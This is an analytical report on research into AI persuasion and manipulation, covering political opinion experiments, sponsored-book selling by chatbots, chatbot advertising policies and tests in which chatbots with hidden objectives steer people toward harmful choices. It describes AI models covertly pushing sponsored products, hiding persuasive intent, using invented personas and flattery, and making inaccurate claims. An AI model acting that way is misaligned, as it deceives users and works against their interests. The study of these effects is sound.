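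To estimate the combined effect of all these methods, the researchers picked out the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. They contained about 22 claims each, of which six or seven (almost 30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

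The falsehoods were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff worked on the study, suggests that a model making more and more claims eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker material. If so, a model that could make as many claims, all of them true, might be just as persuasive. But David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

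A later experiment casts doubt on how general the link between information and persuasion is. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four newer models the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to make three of the models slightly more persuasive, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. Newer models may already argue from facts without being told to, which would explain why the instruction had no overall benefit but not why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

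### Voters and campaign advertisements

The experiments on elections found smaller effects where voters' opinions were probably more settled. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points on a hundred-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points toward Harris, while Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points toward Trump.

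When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points. In Massachusetts, effects on support for legalizing psychedelic drugs also reached double digits. Most Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump long before, but far fewer had a firm opinion about psychedelics.

The chatbots in this study were told to stick to facts, and they mostly used relevant evidence instead of sophisticated psychological techniques. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about a candidate's personality. In all three countries, however, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. A ban or an accuracy rule that applied equally to every party could therefore affect some parties more than others.

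Vargiu and Nai compare these results with a realistic estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the two numbers measure different things, because a person can move three points toward a candidate on a scale and still vote for the opponent.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos more directly. They randomly assigned Americans to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, talk to a chatbot, or watch something unrelated. The video raised the share of people who supported letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok the least, though even Grok was more persuasive than the video. None of the models refused to argue the assigned side in any conversation.

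The video did fairly well given how short it was. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take a couple of minutes to read, and participants also had to write replies. The video may have been more persuasive per minute of attention. Campaigns can also show a video to people who would never agree to discuss tuition fees with a chatbot.

### Debaters and canvassers

It is less clear whether chatbots persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference. The average effect size was 0.02 in favor of the models, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small, and the confidence interval ran from -0.05 to 0.09. This average summarizes the early research reasonably well but is a poor guide to current chatbots, because the search for studies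 ended in May 2025, several of the models date from the GPT-3 era, and in seven of the twelve comparisons participants read a single message instead of having a conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current language models. The researchers collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three of four studies, the persuaders argued for British policies, and the researchers measured participants' opinions before and after. They have since updated the paper with a follow-up survey.

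The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points and ordinary Prolific users by 8.2. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

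The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, see how much each of their own conversations had changed people's views, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours with it, they made about 50% more claims per conversation but were not clearly more persuasive.

When the researchers limited the models to about the coached debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the debaters. Without those limits, the models had written 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds over each reply. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. People who talked to the limited models thought the arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, but their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell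 by much less.

This is good evidence that the advantage depends on how much a model can write, not on special insight into the person. It is less clear why quantity persuades people. More arguments make it more likely that one will suit a particular reader, but people may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. The second possibility is more worrying because a long list would work equally well for a bad case. The test also changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show whether long replies would be as effective if they came slowly enough for people to think about each one.

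The humans were at some disadvantage too. They could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and a canvasser who normally talks to people may be less effective in a text chat. They were also all strangers to the people they were persuading, and a friend, a doctor or a local politician might do better.

### Signing petitions and giving money

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing took more effort than agreeing with a statement in a survey, because participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. In two experiments with 14,779 people, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised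 the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

The chatbot seems to get signatures through a different mechanism from the one that changes opinions. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. Instructing the chatbot to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for getting signatures let the model combine all the others and raised signing by 23.7 points. The others included asking people to plan when and how they would act, getting a small commitment before asking for a larger one, and suggesting that they would regret doing nothing.

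Those techniques are closer than a list of facts to what people usually mean by manipulation, though charities and campaigners have used them openly for years. The differences between the strategies were fairly small, so the psychological ones don't explain the result. Asking somebody to sign, in a friendly conversation, may account for much of it.

The chatbots got most of their extra signatures from people who already supported the cause, but they changed opinions mostly among people who did not. The signature result resembles the reported finding that a subliminal brand name influences only thirsty people, since in both cases people act on something they already want. But the chatbots' effect is large and appeared in two big preregistered experiments, while the largest attempt to confirm the thirst effect failed.

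Claude also increased donations more than professional fundraisers did in the last of the studies comparing AI with experts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation with either Claude or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what each donation would achieve, one of the strategies that had worked in the petition experiments.

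A few pence of unexpected money is easy to give away, so persuading people to donate it doesn't show that a chatbot could triple a charity's income. Similarly, persuading people to sign a petition doesn't show that a chatbot could change their votes as easily.

The advantage is much smaller for written appeals without a conversation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had GPT-4.5 and human writers compose short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Participants gave slightly more in response to the AI's posts in both experiments.

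### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of their effect remained after the same period. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their contest between AI and human experts in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about their political opinions, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to Claude or a canvasser about Save the Children were no longer clearly more generous when they received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

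A single conversation has a small but measurable effect for most of a year. That is far longer than anything in the research on subliminal messages, where the effect on thirsty shoppers was gone after 15 minutes. But the lasting effect is too small to support the idea that one conversation can convert somebody permanently. The fading may not matter in an election, because a campaign could hold most of its conversations in the final week.

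These figures come from people who had one conversation, or a few on different subjects. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day could hear the same position many times, and nobody has yet established whether the effects would accumulate. The effects might add up, as they seem to with ordinary advertising, or people might get bored and stop listening.

Lasting effects can also benefit people. Caffier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories, in which a conversation with a chatbot weakened their belief by about 20% for two months. A ban on all AI persuasion would also forbid conversations like these.

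### The dispute over personalization

Fears about AI persuasion often concern messages that use someone's personal data to find their weak points. Two early papers seemed to confirm these fears. Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages ChatGPT tailored to the recipient were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, in four studies with 1,788 participants. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.2% higher than after a debate with a human who had no such information.

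*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) quotes this result alongside a 64.4% success rate for personalized GPT-4. The two figures appear to be the same finding, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%.

The *Science* study found a much smaller effect from personalization. Models received a participant's opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender, education, party and other details. Personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

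Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Salvi's headline figure compares an AI that had participants' personal data with a human who did not, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with a model. The *Science* study compared the same kinds of models with and without the data, which isolates the effect of personalization. It was also far larger. According to Hölbling and colleagues, Salvi's comparisons involved about 300 people each, and a study that small can easily overstate an effect.

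Matz's studies also differ in their measure and format. Caffier and colleagues describe the participants as rating personalized messages more persuasive, but a message can seem persuasive without changing anybody's mind. A short written message has only one chance to suit its reader, so personal data might be quite useful. In a conversation, even a chatbot that starts with no data learns what the person thinks from their replies. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the data added when the chatbot was already adapting to the person, not the full benefit of adapting.

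Tailoring a message to its reader doesn't guarantee that it will persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 people read texts on ten political questions, and those who read texts GPT-4 had personalized using their profiles changed their opinions no more than those who read neutral ones. Every AI text was personalized, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of personalization. In one of two experiments, Caffier and colleagues found a benefit from matching appeals to a donor's age, sex, politics and religion. In the other, the clearest result was that mismatched appeals did worse.

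On this evidence, a law aimed only at personalized political messages would leave most of the persuasive effect in place. But none of these studies gave a model anything like a year of somebody's private conversations. Details about a user's debts and arguments with their partner are much more useful for persuasion than their age and party, so the small effects of demographic data are weak evidence about how persuasive a chatbot with access to those details could be.

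### Getting people to listen

Nearly everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid. In late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed. They used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and give credit to anyone who changes it. The accounts did not reveal that an AI had written the comments. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor or a trauma counselor, and for some replies the researchers used another model to guess the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

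The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025 and objected that it had broken their rules and used their members as subjects without consent. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish. A draft had reported that the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. This is weak evidence because the human commenters were not a randomly assigned comparison group and some of the AI's success may have come from invented personal experiences. Ethically, the case is closer to subliminal advertising than any other experiment described here. The users read every word, but they did not know that they were talking to a machine, that its life story was false or that anyone was measuring its influence on them.

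The Zurich researchers chose a forum whose members go there to argue. Most people do not seek out arguments, which is why Simon regards getting their attention as the bottleneck. He cites an earlier paper by Chen and colleagues, which estimates that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would pay between $48 and $75 for each person it persuaded with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary. Generating the text costs very little, so most of the money presumably goes on finding an audience.

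Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept this objection. In the paper on expert persuaders, they note that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness does, and that 14-minute conversations would be hard to arrange outside a paid study. In the petition paper, they suggest that attracting people may be the main obstacle to getting them to act.

The objection is much weaker against a persuader who already has an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and the companies that run them pay nothing extra to reach those users. A company that wanted to favor one side could do so in answers people had asked for. The answers would not need to be especially persuasive, because a shift of a point or two among that many people could decide a close election. Because of Simon's bottleneck, hidden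 influence by the owner of a popular chatbot is a more serious concern than open persuasion by a campaign.

### Argument in plain view

In the main mechanism these experiments have measured, a chatbot changes someone's political opinions by presenting a large number of claims, which the person reads and can reply to. The effect is much larger than any that researchers have reliably found for subliminal messages. A rule copied from the British or American broadcasting bans on such messages would not apply, because the chatbot uses no hidden stimulus.

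The effect also does not depend on hiding the attempt to persuade. According to Nature Asia (2025), the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to change their minds, and it still did. In earlier research, labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect either. An effect that persists after disclosure is a sign of manipulation only if the reasons given were bad, since people also change their minds when they hear good arguments. Supporters of a ban would therefore need to show that the reasons were bad before citing these results as evidence that people cannot resist AI persuasion even when they know about it.

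Some information does seem to make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the views of academic economists and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Knowing which side a chatbot is on may therefore protect people better than knowing that it is a chatbot, much as readers allow for a newspaper's politics.

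The stronger case for regulation concerns accuracy. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who received more of them felt just as strongly that they had learned a lot. With 37 claims in 15 minutes, few people could check more than one or two. Readers can see the argument without being able to tell which parts are false, and in that limited respect they are as defenseless as the cinema audience was supposed to be.

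Misleading claims by a chatbot are a problem of deception, which the law usually handles by applying a general standard to one advertisement at a time. But a chatbot can say something different in every conversation, so a regulator who proved that one conversation was misleading would learn little about the next million. To enforce a standard of accuracy, the regulator would have to hold many conversations with the chatbot and count how often it was wrong.

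## The online bookshop experiment and hidden selling by chatbots

In most of the political experiments, people could tell which side the chatbot was arguing for after a reply or two. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot seemed to be helping people choose a book, and most of them did not suspect that it had secret sales instructions.

An earlier study had a similar result. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 asked people about their preferences and then steered them toward one product, which significantly changed their choices. Salvi and colleagues thought that early experiments of this kind were too simple, often offering only two options, so they made theirs more like a real shop.

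### Five versions of one bookshop

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants browsed a catalog of 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one that they expected to receive. Each time a chatbot searched the catalog, it got the five books that best matched the participant's request. The software secretly marked one of them at random as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

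The first study, in January 2026, compared three versions of the shop. The search page put sponsored books at the top of the results. The neutral chatbot also showed them first but described every book in its original catalog wording. The selling chatbot looked the same as the neutral one but was instructed to persuade customers to choose sponsored books.

In February the researchers added two more versions of the selling chatbot. For the labelled version, they warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and put the word "Sponsored" beside those books. For the covert version, they told the model to hide that it was trying to persuade. Each chatbot user talked to one of five models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

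| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Selling chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled selling chatbot | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Covert selling chatbot | 40.7% | 9.5% |

To measure detection, the researchers asked people whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of the selling chatbot's customers reported bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The very low scores for the search page and the neutral chatbot mean less, because those versions had little bias to detect.

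The neutral chatbot did not benefit sponsors significantly more than the search page did, so almost all of the effect came from the sales instruction rather than the conversation itself. The five models did not differ significantly from one another, so a seller could apparently have used any of them.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the selling chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points, the labelled version by 28.7 and the covert version by 13.8. On these figures, a seller would do better to label its recommendations than to make them subtle. It would do best to sell enthusiastically without a label, since most customers didn't notice the selling even then.

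### Faint praise for the other books

Salvi and colleagues had language models check every description for eleven sales techniques and compared how often each appeared for sponsored and non-sponsored books. The selling chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for nearly all sponsored books and almost none of the others, a difference of 96 percentage points. It was also 65 percentage points more likely to connect a sponsored book to the customer's own tastes. Outright false claims were rare.

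The chatbot was 55 percentage points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to a non-sponsored book than to a sponsored one, and 42 points more likely to describe it flatly, with no reason to read it. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a non-sponsored one.

This coolness predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. Customers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot warned them about all the other books and none of the sponsored ones than when it treated both equally. The corresponding figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the customer's tastes. Praise had no significant association with choosing a sponsored book.

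Praise may still have influenced customers. The chatbot praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so the researchers had hardly any conversations without praise to compare. They also did not control which techniques the model used, so a customer who already liked the sponsored book may have led the model to be less enthusiastic about the others.

If the finding is right, this bias would be hard for regulators to detect. Customers know to discount lavish praise, but they are less likely to notice that an assistant says little about the alternatives. Each lukewarm description may be fair by itself, so someone reading a single conversation could find nothing false in it. To see the bias, an investigator would have to compare how the chatbot describes the same book when it is sponsored and when it is not.

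### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version of the shop, and none of the differences was significant. If the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't want, more of its customers should have taken the money, but the experiment found no such effect.

The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three selling versions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by an insignificant 1.2 points with the search page. Only about a third of people had kept their book initially, so a fall of 5 points means that about one in seven of them gave it up, though Salvi and colleagues call these changes modest. Some may have been annoyed at being deceived rather than unhappy with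 the book, which would explain why the share also fell among people whose chatbot had not tried to sell them anything.

This test cannot show whether the buyers lost anything. Someone who valued their own choice at $6 and the sponsored book at $3 would turn down the dollar for either book, so the test would miss the $3 loss. About two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, which shows that most cared little about the choice. People buying a car or a pension would presumably be harder to steer.

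The design also made a loss to the customer unlikely. The sponsored book was always among the five best matches for the request, and the customer paid nothing for it. Real sponsors are not chosen at random, and a company whose product is worse or more expensive than its competitors' may have the most to gain from paying for recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. This shows that models will recommend a bad deal, but travelers might not accept it, because prices are easy to compare.

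The experiment covered one cheap product and a single session of about eleven minutes, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. A regular customer might come to trust such a chatbot more, or to distrust it after a few disappointing books. The 61.2% figure is therefore most relevant to small purchases for which people rely entirely on the chatbot. It could be too low even for those, because a real advertiser would promote its products to the people most likely to want them.

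### Why the labels did so little

Labelling the sponsored books and warning people about them reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of one. The comparison is also a little weaker than the others because the labelled version ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one. But even a 12-point reduction would leave almost half of customers choosing a sponsored book, compared with about a quarter with the neutral chatbot.

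Somebody who reads "Sponsored", likes the sound of the book and takes it anyway has made an informed choice, so choosing a sponsored product does not necessarily mean that the label failed. But the detection scores suggest that many customers did not make an informed choice, since the average was only 35.1% even with the labels on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's advice.

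This seems plausible. On a search page, a "Sponsored" label explains why a product is at the top. Chatbot users would also need to know that the chatbot's warnings about the other books are part of the sales pitch, and a label beside one book doesn't explain that. Sometimes the model even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Some people may not see the label. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a ChatGPT-like chatbot that inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its answers. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality, and gave them tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some participants saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and others saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

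About half of the people in the labelled group did not notice the link, and no more than four clicked it. More people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them, so a disclosure might work better if the chatbot gave it in the conversation. Most users who received ads noticed that the answers mentioned brands, but fewer realized that these mentions were ads. One user said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions."

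People rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. But when Tang and colleagues had a language model grade the answers on a standard test, the chatbot with ads scored lower in every category. Labelling the ads reduced people's trust in the chatbot, which gives a company a reason to make the label easy to miss. These ratings are only rough evidence, because the researchers divided the participants into six groups of about thirty and did not try to design the best possible label.

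A label saying that AI wrote an advertisement would disclose something different. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 participants preferred AI-written advertisements to human-written ones 59.1% of the time. Participants who correctly recognized the AI's work were 21.2 percentage points less likely to prefer it. In a separate study with 400 people, AI advertisements tailored to a reader's personality were about as popular as those written by experts.

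Meguellati and colleagues measured which advertisements people liked rather than which ones sold more, and nobody hid that they were advertisements. Their results mainly suggest that AI can do a copywriter's job very cheaply. This helps small businesses that cannot afford an agency and is no more deceptive than ordinary advertising, so the study gives little support to a ban on all advertisements written by AI.

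Labels may work better on AI agents than on people. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites research in which AI agents choosing products were less likely to select an item marked "Sponsored". An agent that tends to avoid sponsored products could protect its user, provided the agent's maker has no stake in the sale.

### Advertising in today's chatbots

OpenAI first tested advertising in February 2026. By the end of August, its advertising business was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, the company announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service.

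OpenAI promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers. When it began the test, it also said it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Advertisers cannot read users' chats, and the more expensive subscriptions have no ads.

The system that chooses ChatGPT's ads reads the conversation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it turns the chat into search queries to find possible matches, and a specially trained language model interprets the chat and suggests ads. By August, most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases. This mildly optimizes for persuasion, since it favors the ads that users are most likely to act on, but it doesn't change what ChatGPT tells them.

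Newer formats bring advertising closer to the conversation. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected American advertisers. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with the business's AI agent. Schwartz (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that this conversation is separate from the original one and from ChatGPT's "independent answers". In October, Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI was also testing ads that appear while users wait for a reply.

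A Sponsored Agent is probably the closest existing product to the labelled chatbot in the bookshop. But its users have chosen to talk to a particular business, whereas the bookshop's customers had asked for help comparing books. Someone who walks into a car showroom expects a sales pitch and is better prepared for it than someone who has asked a friend which car to buy.

Other companies have different policies. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compiled them from official documents in May 2026:

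| Service | Advertising or shopping features | Stated position on ads and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads based on the whole conversation, with a line explaining the connection | Ads appear below the answer |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries on search pages) | Google's existing search and shopping ads | Ads appear above, below or, in some markets, within the summary |
| Meta AI | Product suggestions; Meta may use conversations to target ads on its other services | Meta discloses no paid placement in answers |
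| Perplexity | Product listings and purchases | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No ads, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placement |

Google's Gemini chatbot is a separate product from its search summaries. In January 2026 the company said it had no current plans to put ads in the Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta's policy shows that keeping ads out of a chatbot's answers doesn't stop a company from using the conversation to choose ads. Someone might tell Meta AI that they are taking up hiking, get impartial advice and later see an ad for boots on Instagram because of that conversation. A rule that only separated ads from answers would allow this, even if the person had confided something much more sensitive than an interest in hiking.

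### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can easily check where ads appear and whether they are labeled. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 search pages that contained one of Google's AI summaries and found sponsored search ads on 164 of the pages, but none inside the summaries. Most of the searches were for information, so a sample of shopping searches would probably have turned up more ads.

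Checking whether a company has tilted the answers is much harder. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot do so without access to OpenAI's training data or methods. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the change in the probability that a system recommends a product, or that a user selects it, when a commercial interest intervenes. Salvi and colleagues could run their chatbot with and without the intervention, but only the company that runs a commercial chatbot can do this directly.

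Outsiders could still look for indirect signs of bias, for example by asking the same questions through free and paid accounts, or by tracking how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising. These tests would probably detect a bias as large as the one in the bookshop experiment, but a small one would be hard to distinguish from the effects of a model update. Well-known brands may also both advertise more and deserve more recommendations.

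Companies have some reason to keep their promises, because a scandal about hidden advertising could drive users away. OpenAI reported in March that its labelled, separate ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, so it may see little need to risk hiding them. But the promises are voluntary, and companies can change their advertising policies. Salvi and colleagues note that companies now experimenting with ads in chatbots had earlier called them a "last resort".

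A company's promise about its own ads may also not cover ads from other sources. Chatbots can get information from outside services through a standard connection called the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* found that some of these services put advertisements in the material they return. The model could then repeat a sales message in its answer even though the chatbot's owner had sold no advertising.

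### Visible words and a hidden purpose

Bookshop customers who noticed nothing still behaved differently, much as the definition of a subliminal message requires. Overall, 61.2% of customers who used the selling chatbot chose a sponsored book. Even if everyone who noticed its bias chose one, about half of those who noticed nothing must have done so too, compared with about a quarter of everyone who used the neutral chatbot. No experiment with flashed brand names has produced such a large effect in a sample of this size.

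The selling chatbot is the nearest parallel to a subliminal message in the research on AI persuasion. Its customers could read every word but missed its purpose, so a law against messages too brief or faint to perceive would not apply. Britain's broadcasting law, with its wider test of whether people are "fully aware", fits their situation better but covers only television and radio. The European Union's AI Act requires actual or likely harm, which the experiment did not show.

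However, a law could not rely only on whether people notice the promotion. Hardly anyone detected the sponsored books on the search page either, yet their placement there had almost no effect. The selling chatbot differed in that it was instructed to favor the sponsor while appearing to give impartial help. That instruction applied to every customer, so an investigator who obtained it could establish what the seller had done without reading thousands of conversations, much as a single frame of film could prove that a broadcaster had hidden a message. But if a company instead trained a model to prefer a sponsor's products, there might be no written instruction to find.

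## Tests of manipulation by AI models

The bookshop's customers often chose what the sponsor wanted, but Salvi and colleagues could not tell whether the customers had chosen badly. That hardly matters in a test of persuasion, where a chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting could score the same as one that frightens a pensioner into buying a useless supplement. A test of manipulation also has to establish how the chatbot changed the person's mind and whether the person ended up worse off.

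*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong of trying to get around someone's judgment, even if the attempt fails. This resembles the argument that hidden messages disrespect even viewers who ignore them. Measuring process harm requires an agreed list of manipulative tactics. Outcome harm is a change in belief or behavior that goes against the person's own interests, so measuring it requires knowing which choice would have been better.

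### Choices with a wrong answer

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote all the options themselves so that they would know which was best. About half of their 233 participants gave their views on purchases, such as a fitness tracker, for an imaginary customer with a stated budget. One of the four options suited the customer. The others were a product with the marks of an online scam, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and a cheap product with a subscription that eventually cost more than the customer could afford. The other participants considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. The best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to avoid it, vent or blame oneself.

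Participants rated the options, talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The neutral version of the chatbot had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best option. A third had the same objective and a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery and false urgency.

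| Chatbot | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the best option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These figures are shares of decisions, and in the rest people kept their original choice. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, but the ones here add up to 100% when unchanged choices are included.

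The gap is measured against a chatbot that gave good advice, so it combines the harm from manipulation with the benefit of good advice. The ratings help to separate these effects. For purchases, the average rating of the best option fell from 6.4 to 5.8 out of 10 when the chatbot had the hidden objective, and from 6.5 to 5.2 when it also had the list of tactics. For emotional problems, the best option's rating hardly fell with either manipulative chatbot, and much of the gap arose because the neutral chatbot raised that rating. The manipulative chatbots made the harmful option they promoted more attractive for both purchases and emotional problems.

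The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, which is probably right, but it doesn't follow that tactics are unimportant. They report how often the chatbot used each tactic only for the version that had the list. The other version was also told to consider the user's vulnerabilities, so it may have used the same tactics without the list.

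Few participants seem to have noticed the hidden objective. When asked for their general impressions after discussing purchases, 13% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden objective mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose chatbot also had the list. Among participants who discussed emotional problems, both figures were under 10%. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

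The main weakness is that participants received the same basic payment, about £8, whether they picked the scam or the sensible product, and the money at risk belonged to an imaginary customer. People spending their own money might look up the seller before buying. The emotional results also depend on the researchers' view of what is good for people, but someone might reasonably want to avoid a friend for a week after a quarrel.

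### Counting manipulative tactics

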